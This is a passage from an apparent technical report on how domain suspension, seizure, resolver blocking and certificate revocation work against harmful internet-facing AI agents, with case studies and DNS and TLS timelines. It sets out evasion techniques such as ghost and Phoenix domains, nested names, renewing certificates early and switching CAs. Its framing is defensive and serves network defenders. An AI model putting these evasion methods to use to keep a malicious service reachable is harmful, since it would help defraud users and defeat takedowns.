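From April 2009, a new version of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 top-level domains, nearly all of them country domains. Each infected machine tried 500 of those names a day. If the operators had registered one name on a given day, each machine would have had a 1% chance of trying it, so about 10,000 out of a million infected machines would have made contact. Registering one new name a day for 30 days would have reached about 26% of the machines (1 − 0.99³⁰).

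The defenders therefore had to block every name, every day, with help from more than 100 registries that answered to different governments. Piscitello calls this standard "zero error", because one missed name can revive a botnet after months of containment. Piscitello's example is a botnet with 100 new names a day, or 10,000 in about three months. Conficker's later version generated that many in under five hours.

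Some generated names already belong to innocent people. A registry would normally want to protect that person, but if the court order lists the name, Piscitello expects the registry to mention the conflict and then obey the order. Blocking the names also did not clean the infected computers, and the later version of Conficker could pass updates directly between machines without using the DNS.

A harmful agent could use generated names to stay in touch with software its operator had already spread, but they would be much less useful for attracting strangers. Somebody's personal assistant doesn't have the formula for generating the names, so a harmful travel agent would still need a stable name or a listing where new clients could find it.

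### Damage to innocent users

To block the Conficker worm's domain names, many registries had to act precisely on thousands of domains. A single order against a domain that many customers share can do a great deal of damage.

No-IP gives people a fixed name for a home computer or camera whose IP address keeps changing. Some of its customers used these names to control malware. On June 30, 2014, Microsoft obtained a court order in Nevada that gave it control of 23 of No-IP's domains. No-IP received no warning, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

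According to The Register (2014), Microsoft intended its name servers to keep answering for No-IP's legitimate customers and drop only the names that malware used. The filtering failed almost at once. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reports that nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. Lemos's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (2014) reports that Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, but the last users were offline for nearly a week.

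EFF and The Register both acknowledged that the action disrupted the malware. In the settlement, however, Microsoft accepted that the company behind No-IP had not knowingly been involved. No-IP could delete names one at a time, so if Microsoft had reported the bad ones, No-IP might have removed them without affecting anyone else.

An earlier mistake involved mooo.com, a domain under which anybody could create a free website. On February 11, 2011, US immigration and customs officers carried out warrants against it and nine other domains that they connected with child sexual abuse images. About 84,000 websites went down, according to WJLTA's *Department of Homeland Security Mistakenly Shuts Down 84,000 Web Sites* (2011). Their visitors saw a notice about child pornography instead. The service returned about two days later. EFF criticised the officers for taking the whole domain when the offending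 material may have been on one or a few names beneath it.

Seizing a shared platform's domain affects every agent on it, so a court that wants to stop only the agent at travel-42.cloudhost.example has to direct its order to the platform. A mistaken seizure can be worse than a mistaken suspension. If the new holder gets a certificate that covers the whole domain, its server receives the requests meant for every innocent agent on the platform, including the private data in them.

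ICANN's *The Value of Assessing Collateral Damage Before Requesting a Domain Seizure* lists questions for investigators to ask before they apply for an order, to find out who else depends on the name. Asking them takes time, but if the domain is shared, investigators may decide after the first answer to approach the platform instead.

### Blocking by resolvers

If the registry and registrar are both outside a court's jurisdiction, the court can order resolver operators in its own country to stop returning the domain's address. The domain stays in the DNS, and anyone using a resolver not covered by the order can still look it up.

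A Paris court ordered DNS resolvers to block websites showing pirated tennis matches to which the broadcaster beIN Sports had rights. Quad9, a Swiss nonprofit foundation that runs a free public resolver, refused. In October 2026 the court set a penalty of €1,000 a day, while beIN had sought €580,000, according to Van der Sar in *DNS Resolver Quad9 Will Leave France After Court Orders Piracy Blocking Penalty*. Quad9 faced about 20 more French cases and decided that it couldn't afford to stay. On November 24, it began refusing every query from France.

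Other resolvers stayed and blocked parts of the list. In Van der Sar's *Quad9 Exits France as Expired Piracy Order Lingers at Google and ISPs*, tests of all 118 listed domains through a French connection gave these results:

| Resolver | Blocked on October 28 | Blocked on November 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 91 | 22 |
| NordVPN | 89 | 20 |
| Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 | 0 | 0 |

The order had expired on November 14, which explains most of the fall, but some blocks remained, including one on ap-live.top, which Van der Sar's news site, TorrentFreak, had registered for research after its previous owner gave it up. A month later, Google and several French internet providers still blocked it. An honest company that buys an old name could inherit a block in the same way. Most of the pirate sites were still online, and the 74 domains that had pointed to two addresses in Hong Kong now pointed to two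 new ones.

Van der Sar's *Court Upholds Belgian Pirate DNS Blocking Order, OpenDNS Exit Looms* reports that a Belgian court upheld an order against Google, Cloudflare and Cisco similar to those in France, and that Cisco plans to suspend its OpenDNS resolver in Belgium while it appeals. Such orders also extend beyond sport. EU DisinfoLab's *Cloudflare v. Arcom* discusses an order that Cloudflare's resolver block sanctioned Russian media for users in France. A government could probably use the same method to keep its residents away from a harmful agent.

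Cloudflare's *Quad9’s withdrawal from France* (2026) treats the case as a warning about compulsory DNS blocking. Cloudflare has an interest in the outcome because it runs a competing resolver under the same pressure. Still, the French result supports part of the complaint, since users lost a service that also protected them from malware and the court didn't get the blocks it had ordered from Quad9.

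### Resolver blocks and agents in data centres

A resolver block affects an assistant only if the assistant uses that resolver from the country concerned. In April, a French court ordered DNS4EU, a resolver with EU funding, to block access to pirate sites "from French territory", according to TorrentFreak's *EU-Funded DNS Provider Must Block Pirate Sites, French Court Rules*. If a user in Lyon asks an assistant running in a Virginia data centre to book a hotel, the lookup for travel.example comes from Virginia, so a block limited to France has no effect.

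Quad9 has the same difficulty telling who is in France. It judges by IP address, so a user in France who connects through a server in Helsinki still gets answers for blocked domains, while a user in Kenya who connects through a French server doesn't.

The assistant's developer can also run its own resolver instead of using an outside one. In an earlier French case, Quad9 argued that anyone can set up their own in a few seconds. The developer's resolver queries the root, the registry and the domain's name servers directly, so no resolver company can refuse the lookup. A harmful agent can look up other services the same way, so an order against French internet providers won't restrict an agent that runs abroad and does its own lookups.

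Resolver blocks are most useful against agents whose clients run on people's own phones and computers and use the resolver supplied by the internet provider. They could also work well if one large supplier ran millions of assistants through the same resolver and a court had jurisdiction over that supplier, because a single order would then cover everyone using those assistants.

Some internet providers return a false address instead of refusing to answer. While the French tennis order was in force, three of them sent visitors for a blocked domain to a page that links to licensed sports broadcasts. An assistant that checks certificates would reject such a page, because the provider has no certificate for the blocked name. Unlike the police after a seizure, the provider can't easily get one, because the CA's remote checks run from outside the provider's network and still reach the real name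 servers.

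## What keeps working after a domain is removed

When a registry removes travel.example from the DNS, whether through a hold or under a court order, it changes only the answers that its own name servers give. It can't withdraw answers that resolvers have stored, close a connection between the agent and a client, or delete a saved copy of the agent card. Clients therefore lose access to the agent anywhere from seconds to days after the removal.

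### The address and the delegation

A resolver that has looked up travel.example usually stores the agent's IP address, which it got from the domain's own name servers. It usually also stores the delegation, which is the list of those name servers that it got from the registry. The address and the delegation have separate TTLs. The company chooses the address's TTL and may set it to a few minutes so that it can move the agent to another machine quickly.

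The delegation normally lasts much longer. In *Ghost Domain Names*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2012) found that 78% of delegations for the million most popular domains had a TTL of two days (172,800 seconds), and another 12% had a TTL of one day. Two days still appears to be normal for .com. A February 2026 message to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, shows a server that handles both .com and .net returning a TTL of 172,800 seconds for the addresses of several .net domains' name servers. The registrant often can't shorten this because some top-level domains support only long, fixed TTLs for delegations, according to *Delegation Revalidation by DNS Resolvers* (Huque, Vixie and Toorop, 2026).

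A resolver doesn't need to query the registry while it has a stored delegation. If its copy of the agent's address expires an hour after the removal, the resolver queries travel.example's name servers directly. They are still running, so they return the address as before. This can repeat until the delegation expires. The resolver then queries the registry again and gets a response that the name doesn't exist.

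### A timetable for travel.example

Suppose somebody reports the agent to its registrar at noon on Monday, and assume the following:

- The registrar takes 24 hours to investigate and set a hold.
- The .example registry works as fast as the .com registry. Verisign's *Registry Operator's Monthly Report* (2026) gives 17.95 seconds for changes to reach the .com name servers in March, against a contractual limit of three minutes for 95% of changes.
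- The address has a TTL of 300 seconds and the delegation has a TTL of 172,800 seconds.
- The agent and the domain's name servers keep running, and resolvers obey both TTLs.
- A connection to the agent lasts six hours, after which the client has to look up the name again.

A new client whose resolver has nothing stored about travel.example fails from noon on Tuesday, give or take 18 seconds. The luckiest new client uses a resolver that fetched the delegation just before the registry removed it. At the end of the two days, that resolver asks the domain's name servers one last time and stores the address for another five minutes:

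172,800 + 300 = 173,100 seconds, or 48 hours and 5 minutes

A client that is already connected doesn't need the DNS, because the connection runs between two IP addresses. If it connected just before the removal, it stays in contact until 18:00 on Tuesday. It may then be able to reconnect using a stored delegation. The last time it could reconnect is 12:05 on Thursday, and it would then stay connected for six more hours.

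| Client | Earliest loss of contact | Latest loss of contact |
|---|---|---|
| New client | Tuesday, 12:00 | Thursday, 12:05 |
| Client that connected just before the removal | Tuesday, 18:00 | Thursday, 18:05 |

The DNS doesn't limit how long a connection can last, so the second row depends entirely on the six-hour assumption. These late clients get no warning because the agent's certificate is still valid. The delay is the same after a seizure, and for two days some clients may reach the police server while others still reach the original agent.

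Most clients fall between the extremes. If a busy resolver renews the delegation whenever it expires, its copy could be any age when the domain is removed, so about half of such resolvers should lose the name within 24 hours. Some lose it sooner because of their software. Li, Liu and colleagues examined eight popular resolver programs in *Ghost Domain Reloaded* and found that four store any record for at most a day by default. That limit brings the latest time for a new client forward to 12:05 on Wednesday. Obscure agents disappear fastest because few resolvers have stored anything about them.

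The registrar's 24-hour response time matters as much as the TTLs. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most phishing domains stayed up for several tens of hours before anyone took them down. If a registrar takes two weeks, an extra two days makes little difference.

The DNS operator can shorten the wait by no longer answering for travel.example when the registry removes the delegation. Resolvers that still have the delegation stored then can't get new addresses, and the last stored addresses expire within five minutes. Someone who needs a phishing agent gone quickly should therefore contact the DNS operator as well as the registrar. This won't help if the agent's own operator runs the name servers. A resolver's operator can also delete its stored records by hand, but only its own users benefit.

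Reversing a mistaken suspension is quicker. When .com answers that a name doesn't exist, resolvers may store that answer for only 900 seconds, according to the DNS records Wirewiki displays. If .example has the same setting, the travel company should be reachable again about 15 minutes after the registrar lifts the hold.

### Resolvers that use expired answers

The timetable depends on resolvers discarding expired records, but some are designed to keep them. An internet standard lets a resolver return an expired answer when it can't reach a domain's name servers, so that users can still reach the website during the outage. Li and colleagues report a suggested limit of one to three days. This makes the DNS operator's intervention less effective, because a resolver may treat the lack of response as an outage and keep returning the old address.

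A proposal called optimistic DNS would go further by having a resolver return an expired answer immediately and look for a new one in the background. The proposal is described in *DNS topics at IETF 126* (2026), an article from APNIC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Supporters consider this harmless because the old answer is normally used once, and they add that the user gets a faster reply. Critics reply that a domain's operator who wanted resolvers to keep an answer longer could have set a longer TTL.

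The proposal has no limit on the age of the expired answer, although some participants have discussed adding one. Suppose the registry removed travel.example five days ago and nobody has asked a certain resolver about it since. The next client would get the old address and could connect to the agent, and the one after that would get an error. Each resolver could send only one extra client to the agent, but there are many resolvers, and if the agent is used for phishing, each of those clients is a possible victim. APNIC's article calls the idea "evil" because it takes control of the data's freshness away from its source.

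### Ghost domains

An agent's operator could also try to prolong the delay, and Jiang and colleagues showed that many resolvers allowed this. After a removal, a resolver with a stored delegation still queries the domain's own name servers. Those servers could send it a new list of name servers with a new TTL, and the resolver would accept that list in place of the registry's. The operator could keep renewing the delegation in this way for as long as somebody kept sending the resolver suitable queries. Jiang and colleagues called such a domain a ghost domain.

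In August 2011, Jiang and colleagues tested 19,045 open resolvers, which answer queries from anyone. They created names under their own domain, got the resolvers to store them, removed the names four hours later and then checked every resolver every ten minutes for a week. More than 93% still returned a removed name after its TTL had run out, and more than 70% did so a week later. For comparison, they removed one name without trying to keep it in the resolvers' caches. About 10% of the resolvers kept returning that name too, which the researchers attributed to very old software.

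The flaw was present in the latest version of BIND, the leading resolver program, and in PowerDNS. Of ten well-known public resolver addresses, only Google's two were safe. Jiang and colleagues found no evidence that criminals had already used the method.

Software makers responded by letting a domain change its list of name servers but not extend how long a resolver stores that list. This mostly stopped the original method, which kept a removed name working on only 1.4% of resolvers when Li and colleagues tried it in 2022.

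However, Li and colleagues found two new methods, which they named Phoenix Domain. The timing method exploits the moment when a stored delegation expires, and it can keep travel.example itself resolving. It worked against four of the eight programs, including BIND and Unbound. The nested-name method relies on resolvers querying the closest name servers they know. If a resolver has stored a separate delegation for a name beneath travel.example, that name can keep resolving after travel.example stops. This method worked against all eight programs and all 41 public resolver services they tested, including those of Google and Cloudflare.

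| | Original method, 2011 | Nested-name method, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolvers tested | 19,045 | 210,029 |
| Still answering soon after the TTL ran out | Over 93% | 89% |
| Still answering after a week | Over 70% | 40% |
| Still answering after a month | Not tested | 25% |

The 89% figure comes from a shorter run with a ten-minute TTL, and the two figures below it come from a month-long run with a one-day TTL. Li and colleagues didn't try the timing method at this scale because they would have had to adjust it for each resolver. Both studies counted open resolvers, some of which may have very few users, so the percentages don't measure the share of people who could still have reached a removed domain.

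The nested-name method would do little for a harmful travel agent that needs strangers to find it. The name travel.example stops resolving on schedule, and an assistant that has only that name gets an error. Only a series of ever longer names beneath it survives, and a client needs to have the current one. Like Conficker's generated names, this method suits software the operator already controls. The long names are also conspicuous, since more than 99% of the 7.7 million names in a year of DNS logs had ten or fewer labels, the parts between the dots. The timing method is more dangerous for this kind of agent because ordinary clients can keep using the ordinary name.

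### Repairs to resolvers

By the time Li and colleagues published in 2023, seven software makers and 15 public resolver services had confirmed the problem. The makers of Unbound, Technitium and MaraDNS had released fixes. Microsoft replied that the problem lay in the DNS protocol and was not specific to its product.

In April, Surý (2026) announced in *BIND 9.21+/9.22* that BIND's development version now takes delegations only from the parent zone, which for travel.example means the registry. The domain's own list no longer replaces the registry's. The developers planned to include the change in version 9.22 later that year.

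Surý, Vidal and Hunt (2026) argue in *Parent-Centric Delegation Handling in DNS Resolvers* that this completely defeats the 2012 method and the timing method, but only partly defeats the nested-name method. Li and colleagues' results support the claim about the nested-name method. One form of it worked in 2022 against Google's public resolver, which Surý and colleagues say already trusted only the parent.

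Huque and colleagues propose a repair that also covers nested names. Their resolver would query the registry again when the delegation's TTL runs out, or earlier if a related record has a shorter TTL. If the registry no longer lists travel.example, the resolver must stop using everything it has stored for that name and any name beneath it. It should therefore detect a removal within one delegation TTL, which would restore the two-day limit in the timetable. Li and colleagues rated this type of check fully effective against both of their methods.

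The proposal is still a draft six years after its first version. *Delegation Revalidation* (Huque, Toorop and Vixie, 2026), a slide presentation, stresses that it is optional and remarks that "Resolver implementers do their own thing!" The draft also recommends asking the domain's own servers for their list of name servers, which APNIC's article criticizes as extra work that adds no real protection. That criticism doesn't apply to asking the registry again, which is what makes removals take effect.

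DNSSEC could also help against ghost domains. A resolver can get the fingerprint of a domain's signing key only from the registry, so a removed domain can't renew it. Jiang and colleagues expected a ghost domain's answers to fail validation once the fingerprint expired. A client that accepts only signed answers, as the DAN proposal requires, should then reject them. Ordinary clients accept unsigned answers, so this wouldn't protect them.

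The repairs have probably reduced the 2022 percentages, but each resolver's operator has to install them. Careless operation also causes some of the problem. At the end of the month-long test, 3,929 resolvers (1.9%) still returned a removed name, although nobody had tried to keep it resolving.

### Saved cards, fixed settings and catalogue copies

An agent's details can outlast its domain by years in saved agent cards, in client settings where a developer has typed the endpoint, and in copies of its entry in other people's catalogues. None of these has a DNS TTL, and the registry can't delete them.

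A saved card gives the endpoint as a web address, and if that address contains a name, the client must look the name up whenever it opens a new connection. In the timetable, a client can't use a saved card that lists only `https://grpc.travel.example/a2a` to open new connections after 12:05 on Thursday, but a card that also lists the endpoint at agents.cloudhost.example still works.

Even that endpoint may not work for long if the assistant logs in with access tokens from login.travel.example, because it can't replace an expired token once that name stops resolving.

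Clients that regularly download a fresh copy of the card will get an error, and their developers have to decide whether to discard the old copy or keep it. If the client discards the old card, suspending travel.example also cuts the client off from the endpoint at cloudhost.example. That would make suspension more effective against a harmful agent, but an honest company would lose the same clients whenever its website was temporarily down. If the client keeps the old card, it may go on trusting a stolen signing key that the company has since replaced.

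After a domain is removed, a saved card helps only the client that saved it, but a catalogue copy can bring in new clients if it lists an endpoint that still resolves. Anyone trying to stop a harmful agent therefore needs to check the copied entries for endpoints on other domains, then contact the catalogue operators or the companies behind those domains.

### Agents that only make outgoing calls

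Some agents never accept requests from outside. An agent might run on a rented server, read its instructions from a file and try stolen passwords on other companies' systems. It has no endpoint, agent card or domain of its own, so a registrar has nothing to suspend. The travel agent's program can also keep contacting an airline and buying tickets with an API key after travel.example disappears, although customers can no longer reach it by name.

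An agent of this kind still depends on names that other people control. Many agents send each step of their work to an AI model run by an outside provider, at an address such as api.modelco.example. If that name stopped resolving, the agent would fail the next time it needed a new connection and had no stored address. Removing the name would also disrupt the provider's other customers, so it is more practical for the provider to close the agent's account. Closing an account doesn't stop an agent that runs an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, on its operator's own machine.

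The agent may also need a search engine, a payment service or a library of software packages. The operators of these services can refuse to serve the agent if they can distinguish it from their other customers. The agent also needs its victims' domain names, but removing a hospital's domain to protect the hospital would cause the kind of disruption the attacker wants.

Removal is more useful when the harmful software depends on a domain that its operator controls. For example, a local MCP server might send email for its user and secretly copy every message to an address at collector.example. If the registry removes collector.example, the copies stop arriving once cached DNS records expire. The user may never notice, because the ordinary messages still go out.

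Like any local server, the program stays installed, and its developer could publish an update that sends the copies to a different domain. A package library can stop the update by removing the package.

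## Revoking a certificate or refusing to renew it

If the registrar and the registry both leave travel.example in the DNS, clients can still find the agent that asks for bank passwords. But the certificate authority (CA) can revoke the agent's certificate, or let it expire and refuse to issue another. Either way, clients that check the certificate should refuse to connect.

Much of the software that agents use to make connections checks a certificate's expiry date but never checks whether the certificate has been revoked. Refusing to renew a certificate therefore affects more clients than revoking it, but only after the current certificate expires.

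### Who can ask for a revocation, and on what grounds

Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, the certificate holder or the CA itself can start a revocation. Anyone else, such as a deceived customer or a police officer, can send the CA a "Certificate Problem Report". The CA must accept reports at any hour. Within 24 hours of receiving one, it must investigate and send its first findings to the person who complained and the certificate holder, so the agent's operator may learn of the complaint before the CA has decided whether to revoke.

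The deadline for revoking depends on the reason:

| Reason | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The holder asks for it, or never authorised the original request | 24 hours |
| Somebody else has the private key or could easily compute it | 24 hours |
| The CA can no longer rely on its check of domain control | 24 hours |
| There is evidence that the certificate was misused | 5 days |
| The holder has seriously broken the CA's terms | 5 days |
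| The holder may no longer legally use the domain, for instance after a court ruling | 5 days |
| A certificate covering every name under a domain served a fraudulently misleading one | 5 days |
| The certificate contains errors or breaks the Forum's rules | 5 days |

Most of these reasons concern stolen keys and mistakes in issuing. To revoke the certificate of the agent that collects bank passwords, the CA would have to treat the agent's conduct as misuse or as a breach of the CA's terms. The Forum doesn't define misuse, so the decision depends largely on what those terms say and how strictly the CA reads them. A court-ordered seizure of the domain name gives the CA a clearer reason to revoke, because the old registrant has lost the right to use the name. The reason is less clear when a registrar suspends the name, since the company still holds the registration.

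Within the deadline, the CA should weigh the likely harm, the damage to innocent users and the source of the complaint. For example, the Forum says a police complaint about illegal activity should carry more weight than a customer's complaint about undelivered goods.

CAs sometimes miss these deadlines. Mozilla's incident record *SHECA* describes a CA that had to revoke a batch of certificates by October 13, 2025, but postponed the last of them to October 21. Mozilla has also proposed simplifying the grounds for revocation. Minutes from the CA/Browser Forum (2025) mention a new code for "non-controversial revocations", which would hardly describe a revocation over an agent's conduct.

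Unlike a domain suspension, a revocation is permanent. A CA that revokes the travel company's certificate by mistake has to issue a new one. This is usually quick, so the mistake harms an honest company less than a wrongful suspension would. But revocation alone achieves little against a dishonest company, which can get a new certificate just as quickly unless the CA refuses to issue one.

### How clients learn about a revocation

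Revocation leaves the certificate unchanged. The agent's server can keep presenting it, and the signature on it is still genuine, so a client has to learn about the revocation from a source other than the certificate.

The oldest source of revocation information is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which the CA lists the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. The CA must publish an updated list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. The client finds the list's address in the certificate, downloads the list, checks its signature and date, and looks for the certificate's serial number.

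APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) shows one such list from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues more certificates than any other. The list has 1,562 entries and is valid for nine days, during which a client may keep using its copy. Even a client that checks carefully could accept the agent's certificate for 14 days after a report, if the CA takes the full five days to act and the client downloaded a fresh copy of the old list just before the new one appeared.

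The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a client ask the CA whether a single certificate has been revoked. The query slows down the connection and shows the CA which services the client uses. If no answer arrives, many clients connect anyway, so an attacker who can block the query can defeat the check. OCSP was also expensive to run. According to APNIC, Let's Encrypt was answering about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at the start of 2025. The Forum made OCSP optional for CAs in March 2024, and Let's Encrypt no longer supports it.

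A server can save the client this query by fetching the CA's answer itself and attaching it to the handshake, which is called stapling. Stapling is little use against a harmful agent, because the agent's operator controls the server and has no reason to attach an answer showing that the certificate has been revoked.

Browser makers now mostly collect revocations themselves and send them to users' browsers. Google gathers CRLs and sends Chrome a short selection, which had 1,081 entries when APNIC's author downloaded it, fewer than the single Let's Encrypt list. Microsoft's Edge has followed Chrome since 2018 in making no online checks for most certificates, according to *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022). Apple collects revocations from the CAs its devices trust, as *How Do Browsers Handle Revoked SSL/TLS Certificates?* describes. Mozilla's system, CRLite, compresses the data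 instead of selecting from it. According to APNIC, this reduces the data from 6.7 gigabytes to 1.3 megabytes, small enough to send to every copy of Firefox.

These lists can still miss a revoked certificate. In a test published by APNIC, a Let's Encrypt certificate for a test site was issued and revoked on April 21, 2026, and was confirmed to be on the CA's revocation list. After 48 hours, Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still connected to the site without a warning.

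This was only one certificate, revoked within hours of being issued, and the browsers' data may not have covered certificates that new. But a phishing agent on a domain bought last week would also have a new certificate, so browsers might miss its revocation too.

### Whether agents check

Somebody's personal assistant is usually not a browser. It is more likely to be a program in Python, JavaScript or Go that runs on a Linux server and uses the language's ordinary library for TLS. (An assistant that operates a real browser for its user gets that browser's checks.)

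Outside browsers, software on Linux doesn't check revocation when it makes HTTPS connections, according to Ochtman, in *Upki*, while Windows and macOS have system services for this. *Addressing Linux's Missing PKI Infrastructure* names curl, a common tool for making web requests, along with package managers and language runtimes. The details differ by language and operating system:

- **curl.** On Linux, a standard build accepts a revoked certificate. A user's test in *Is there a CRL push infrastructure for Linux* shows the Windows version rejecting one without any special settings.
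- **Go.** The standard function for verifying a certificate checks its expiry date and its chain of signatures but not revocation, as DeepSource's *Audit required* warns developers. Go can read a stapled OCSP answer, but Cossack Labs found that it doesn't process one by default. On macOS and Windows, Go leaves verification to the operating system, so the result there may be different.
- **Python.** A developer can load a revocation list and switch on the check, as Python Security's *Python SSL and TLS security* explains. In Python's *Broken CRL functionality in ssl.py*, a bug report, the developer Christian Heimes made the check work by downloading one CA's list by hand, converting it to another format and giving it to the program. An assistant that deals with strangers would need current lists from every CA they might use.
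- **Java.** The standard TLS library has revocation checking switched off by default, according to Play Framework's *Configuring Certificate Revocation*.

Node.js, which runs many JavaScript agents, is also a language runtime, so the general warning about Linux applies to it. A2A and MCP software kits normally build on libraries like these. A kit that leaves TLS to the library accepts a revoked certificate whenever the library does, unless the developer of the kit or the agent adds a check.

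Revocation checking on Linux may soon improve. Canonical, which develops Ubuntu Linux, is funding upki, a program that downloads Mozilla's compressed revocation data every two hours and checks certificates without contacting the CA. In July, *Try the `upki` preview for Ubuntu* (2026) showed curl rejecting a revoked certificate once upki was connected to OpenSSL, the TLS library that curl and many other programs use. Canonical aimed to include upki by default in Ubuntu 26.10, the October release.

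Programs that use a patched OpenSSL in the standard way would check revocation without changes of their own. Programs that override OpenSSL's verification would need separate work, and so might Node.js, which usually comes with its own copy of OpenSSL. Many servers also run the same Linux release for years. For now, many server-based clients will probably keep accepting an agent's revoked certificate until it expires.

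### How long a revoked certificate remains usable

For a client that ignores revocation, only the expiry date matters. Let L be the certificate's lifetime. If the certificate is equally likely to be at any age when the CA revokes it, the average time left is:

L ÷ 2

That is 45 days for a certificate that lasts 90 days, and 80 hours for one that lasts 160 hours.

Operators rarely use a certificate until its last day, though. Let's Encrypt suggests renewing about two-thirds of the way through, in Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*. Certbot, a free program from the EFF that obtains certificates automatically, renews when a third of the lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days. The newest certificate is therefore never close to expiry. If the operator renews at age R, the newest certificate's age is between zero and R, and the average time left is:

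L − R ÷ 2

For a 90-day certificate, R is 60 days and the average rises from 45 days to 60. For a 160-hour certificate, R is 80 hours and the average rises from 80 hours to 120. The table applies Certbot's rule to the maximum lifetimes that the Forum allows and to two of Let's Encrypt's current options.

| Certificate | Lifetime | Average time left, any age equally likely | Average time left with early renewal |
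|---|---|---|---|
| Forum maximum now | 200 days | 100 days | 133 days |
| Forum maximum from March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 67 days |
| Forum maximum from March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days | 31 days |
| Let's Encrypt default | 90 days | 45 days | 60 days |
| Let's Encrypt short-lived | 160 hours | 80 hours | 120 hours |

These averages assume that operators don't expect action against their agent. An operator who renews the certificate every day always has nearly a full lifetime left on it, so the second column of the table is the worst case for anyone planning to act against a harmful agent.

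Short-lived certificates make revocation almost unnecessary. A 160-hour certificate expires on its own in less than seven days, while revocation could take 14 days to reach a careful client. In *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025*, Aas (2025) gave the poor record of revocation as a reason to offer short-lived certificates. The Forum doesn't require CAs to revoke certificates that last seven days or less. Let's Encrypt still puts the address of a revocation list in its short-lived certificates but may stop, according to Let's Encrypt's *Profiles*.

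But the agent's operator decides whether to use a short-lived certificate. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* describes them as opt-in, with no plan to make them the default. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* reports that most of the CA's certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026. An honest company has a good reason to choose a short lifetime, because a thief who steals its private key can then use it for only a few days. An operator who fears being refused renewal will probably prefer the longest lifetime available. The CA/Browser Forum's reductions in the maximum lifetime therefore limit this operator more than any optional short lifetime that a CA offers.

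### Refusing to issue another certificate

About 15 years ago, Adam Langley of Google proposed replacing revocation with certificates that last only a few days. "If you want to 'revoke' a certificate, just stop renewing it", Langley wrote, as quoted by APNIC. This works with ordinary agent software because the expiry date is in the certificate, so the client doesn't need a revocation list or a response from the CA. Go's standard certificate check, for example, rejects expired certificates but doesn't check for revocation.

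Suppose the CA decides in early June that it will no longer issue certificates for travel.example, and the agent has a 90-day certificate that expires on July 31. Certbot first tries to renew at the beginning of July, with about 30 days left. The CA rejects the request, and the operator learns of the refusal. The agent keeps accepting connections for the rest of the month. On August 1, clients that check dates begin to reject the certificate. Connections opened earlier can stay open because clients check the certificate only during the handshake.

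If a certificate authority (CA) refuses to renew a 160-hour certificate, the first rejection comes about 80 hours before expiry. Early renewal is meant to give honest companies time to fix faults, but it also gives a harmful agent's operator that time to find another CA.

The refusal has to cover the domain name, and preferably the operator's account too, because a CA that rejects one request but accepts the next only delays the operator. The Forum lets each CA keep its own list of names that need extra scrutiny, which may include names from requests it has rejected and certificates it has revoked. It doesn't require CAs to share these lists or to follow one another's refusals.

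### How losing a domain blocks renewal

Once the registry removes travel.example from the DNS, the company can't prove to any CA that it controls the name, since the CA's checks depend on the DNS. Let's Encrypt has been preparing a method in which the operator publishes one DNS record and leaves it there for every later renewal. This method would fail too, because the CA still has to read the record.

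A suspension therefore has a second effect when the certificate expires. Clients that saved the address 192.0.2.10 can then no longer confirm that the machine belongs to the travel company.

The delay can be longer than the certificate's remaining life, because a CA may issue a new certificate on the strength of an earlier check. Suppose Let's Encrypt confirmed control just before the registry removed the domain, and the company asks for one more certificate at the last permitted moment:

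| Let's Encrypt certificate | Reuse of an earlier check | Lifetime | Latest expiry after the domain's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default now | 30 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Default from February 10, 2027 | 10 days | 64 days | 74 days |
| Default from February 16, 2028 | 7 hours | 45 days | 45 days and 7 hours |
| Short-lived | 7 hours | 160 hours | 167 hours |

The 120 days is an upper limit that few operators would reach. When an earlier check is more than a few hours old, Let's Encrypt must look again for CAA records, which list the CAs a registrant permits, and a problem with that lookup could stop it from issuing the certificate. Somebody could also tell the CA that the old check is no longer reliable. If the CA agrees, it has 24 hours to revoke the certificate, though this has no effect on clients that ignore revocation.

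After travel.example is seized, the new holder and the old operator may both have valid certificates for it until the old operator's certificate expires. Ordinary clients will accept whichever machine they reach.

### Switching to another CA

If the company still controls travel.example, one CA's refusal is a small obstacle. Another CA's automated checks of that control take minutes, and the company will probably pass them. Clients will normally accept the new certificate because their lists of trusted CAs include both organisations. The agent keeps its name, address, agent card and accounts, so switching CAs is much easier than replacing a suspended domain.

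CAA records don't help outsiders stop the operator of a harmful agent from switching to another CA, because the operator publishes the records and can change them. Certificate Transparency logs are more useful, because an investigator who watches them for travel.example can see which CA issued the replacement certificate and report the agent to that CA. But each report starts a new investigation, and the second CA may interpret the evidence differently.

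A refusal could also affect the wrong people. The travel agent's second endpoint, at agents.cloudhost.example, uses the hosting company's certificate. Revoking the certificate for travel.example would leave that endpoint working, but revoking the hosting company's certificate would affect every other customer who depends on it.

### Private CAs and stored keys

Even if every public CA refused the travel company, it could create a CA and sign its own certificates. Ordinary clients would reject them because the new CA isn't on their lists. But a developer can change a program's list. An example in Python's documentation uses one line of code to load a file of CAs the developer has chosen. The Forum's rules don't cover a CA that software suppliers haven't added to their products, so its owner sets the grounds for revocation, if any.

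Many honest companies use private CAs to connect their own machines or a closed group of partners, and these CAs may become more common between agents. When the travel agent buys tickets, the airline may want the agent to present a certificate too, but on July 8, 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped offering certificates that identify clients. If the airline runs a private CA for its partners, it can shut out a harmful travel agent by refusing to renew that agent's certificate. The airline doesn't need anyone else's consent, but its decision protects only itself and others that rely on its CA.

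A client can also store the agent's public key and check it at each connection, without requiring a CA's signature. The company can keep the same key when it renews a certificate or changes CAs, so the client continues to recognise the agent. If the client checks only the key, revoking the certificate or letting it expire has no effect. The proposals for publishing keys through DANE have a similar result, except that the client gets the key from the DNS.

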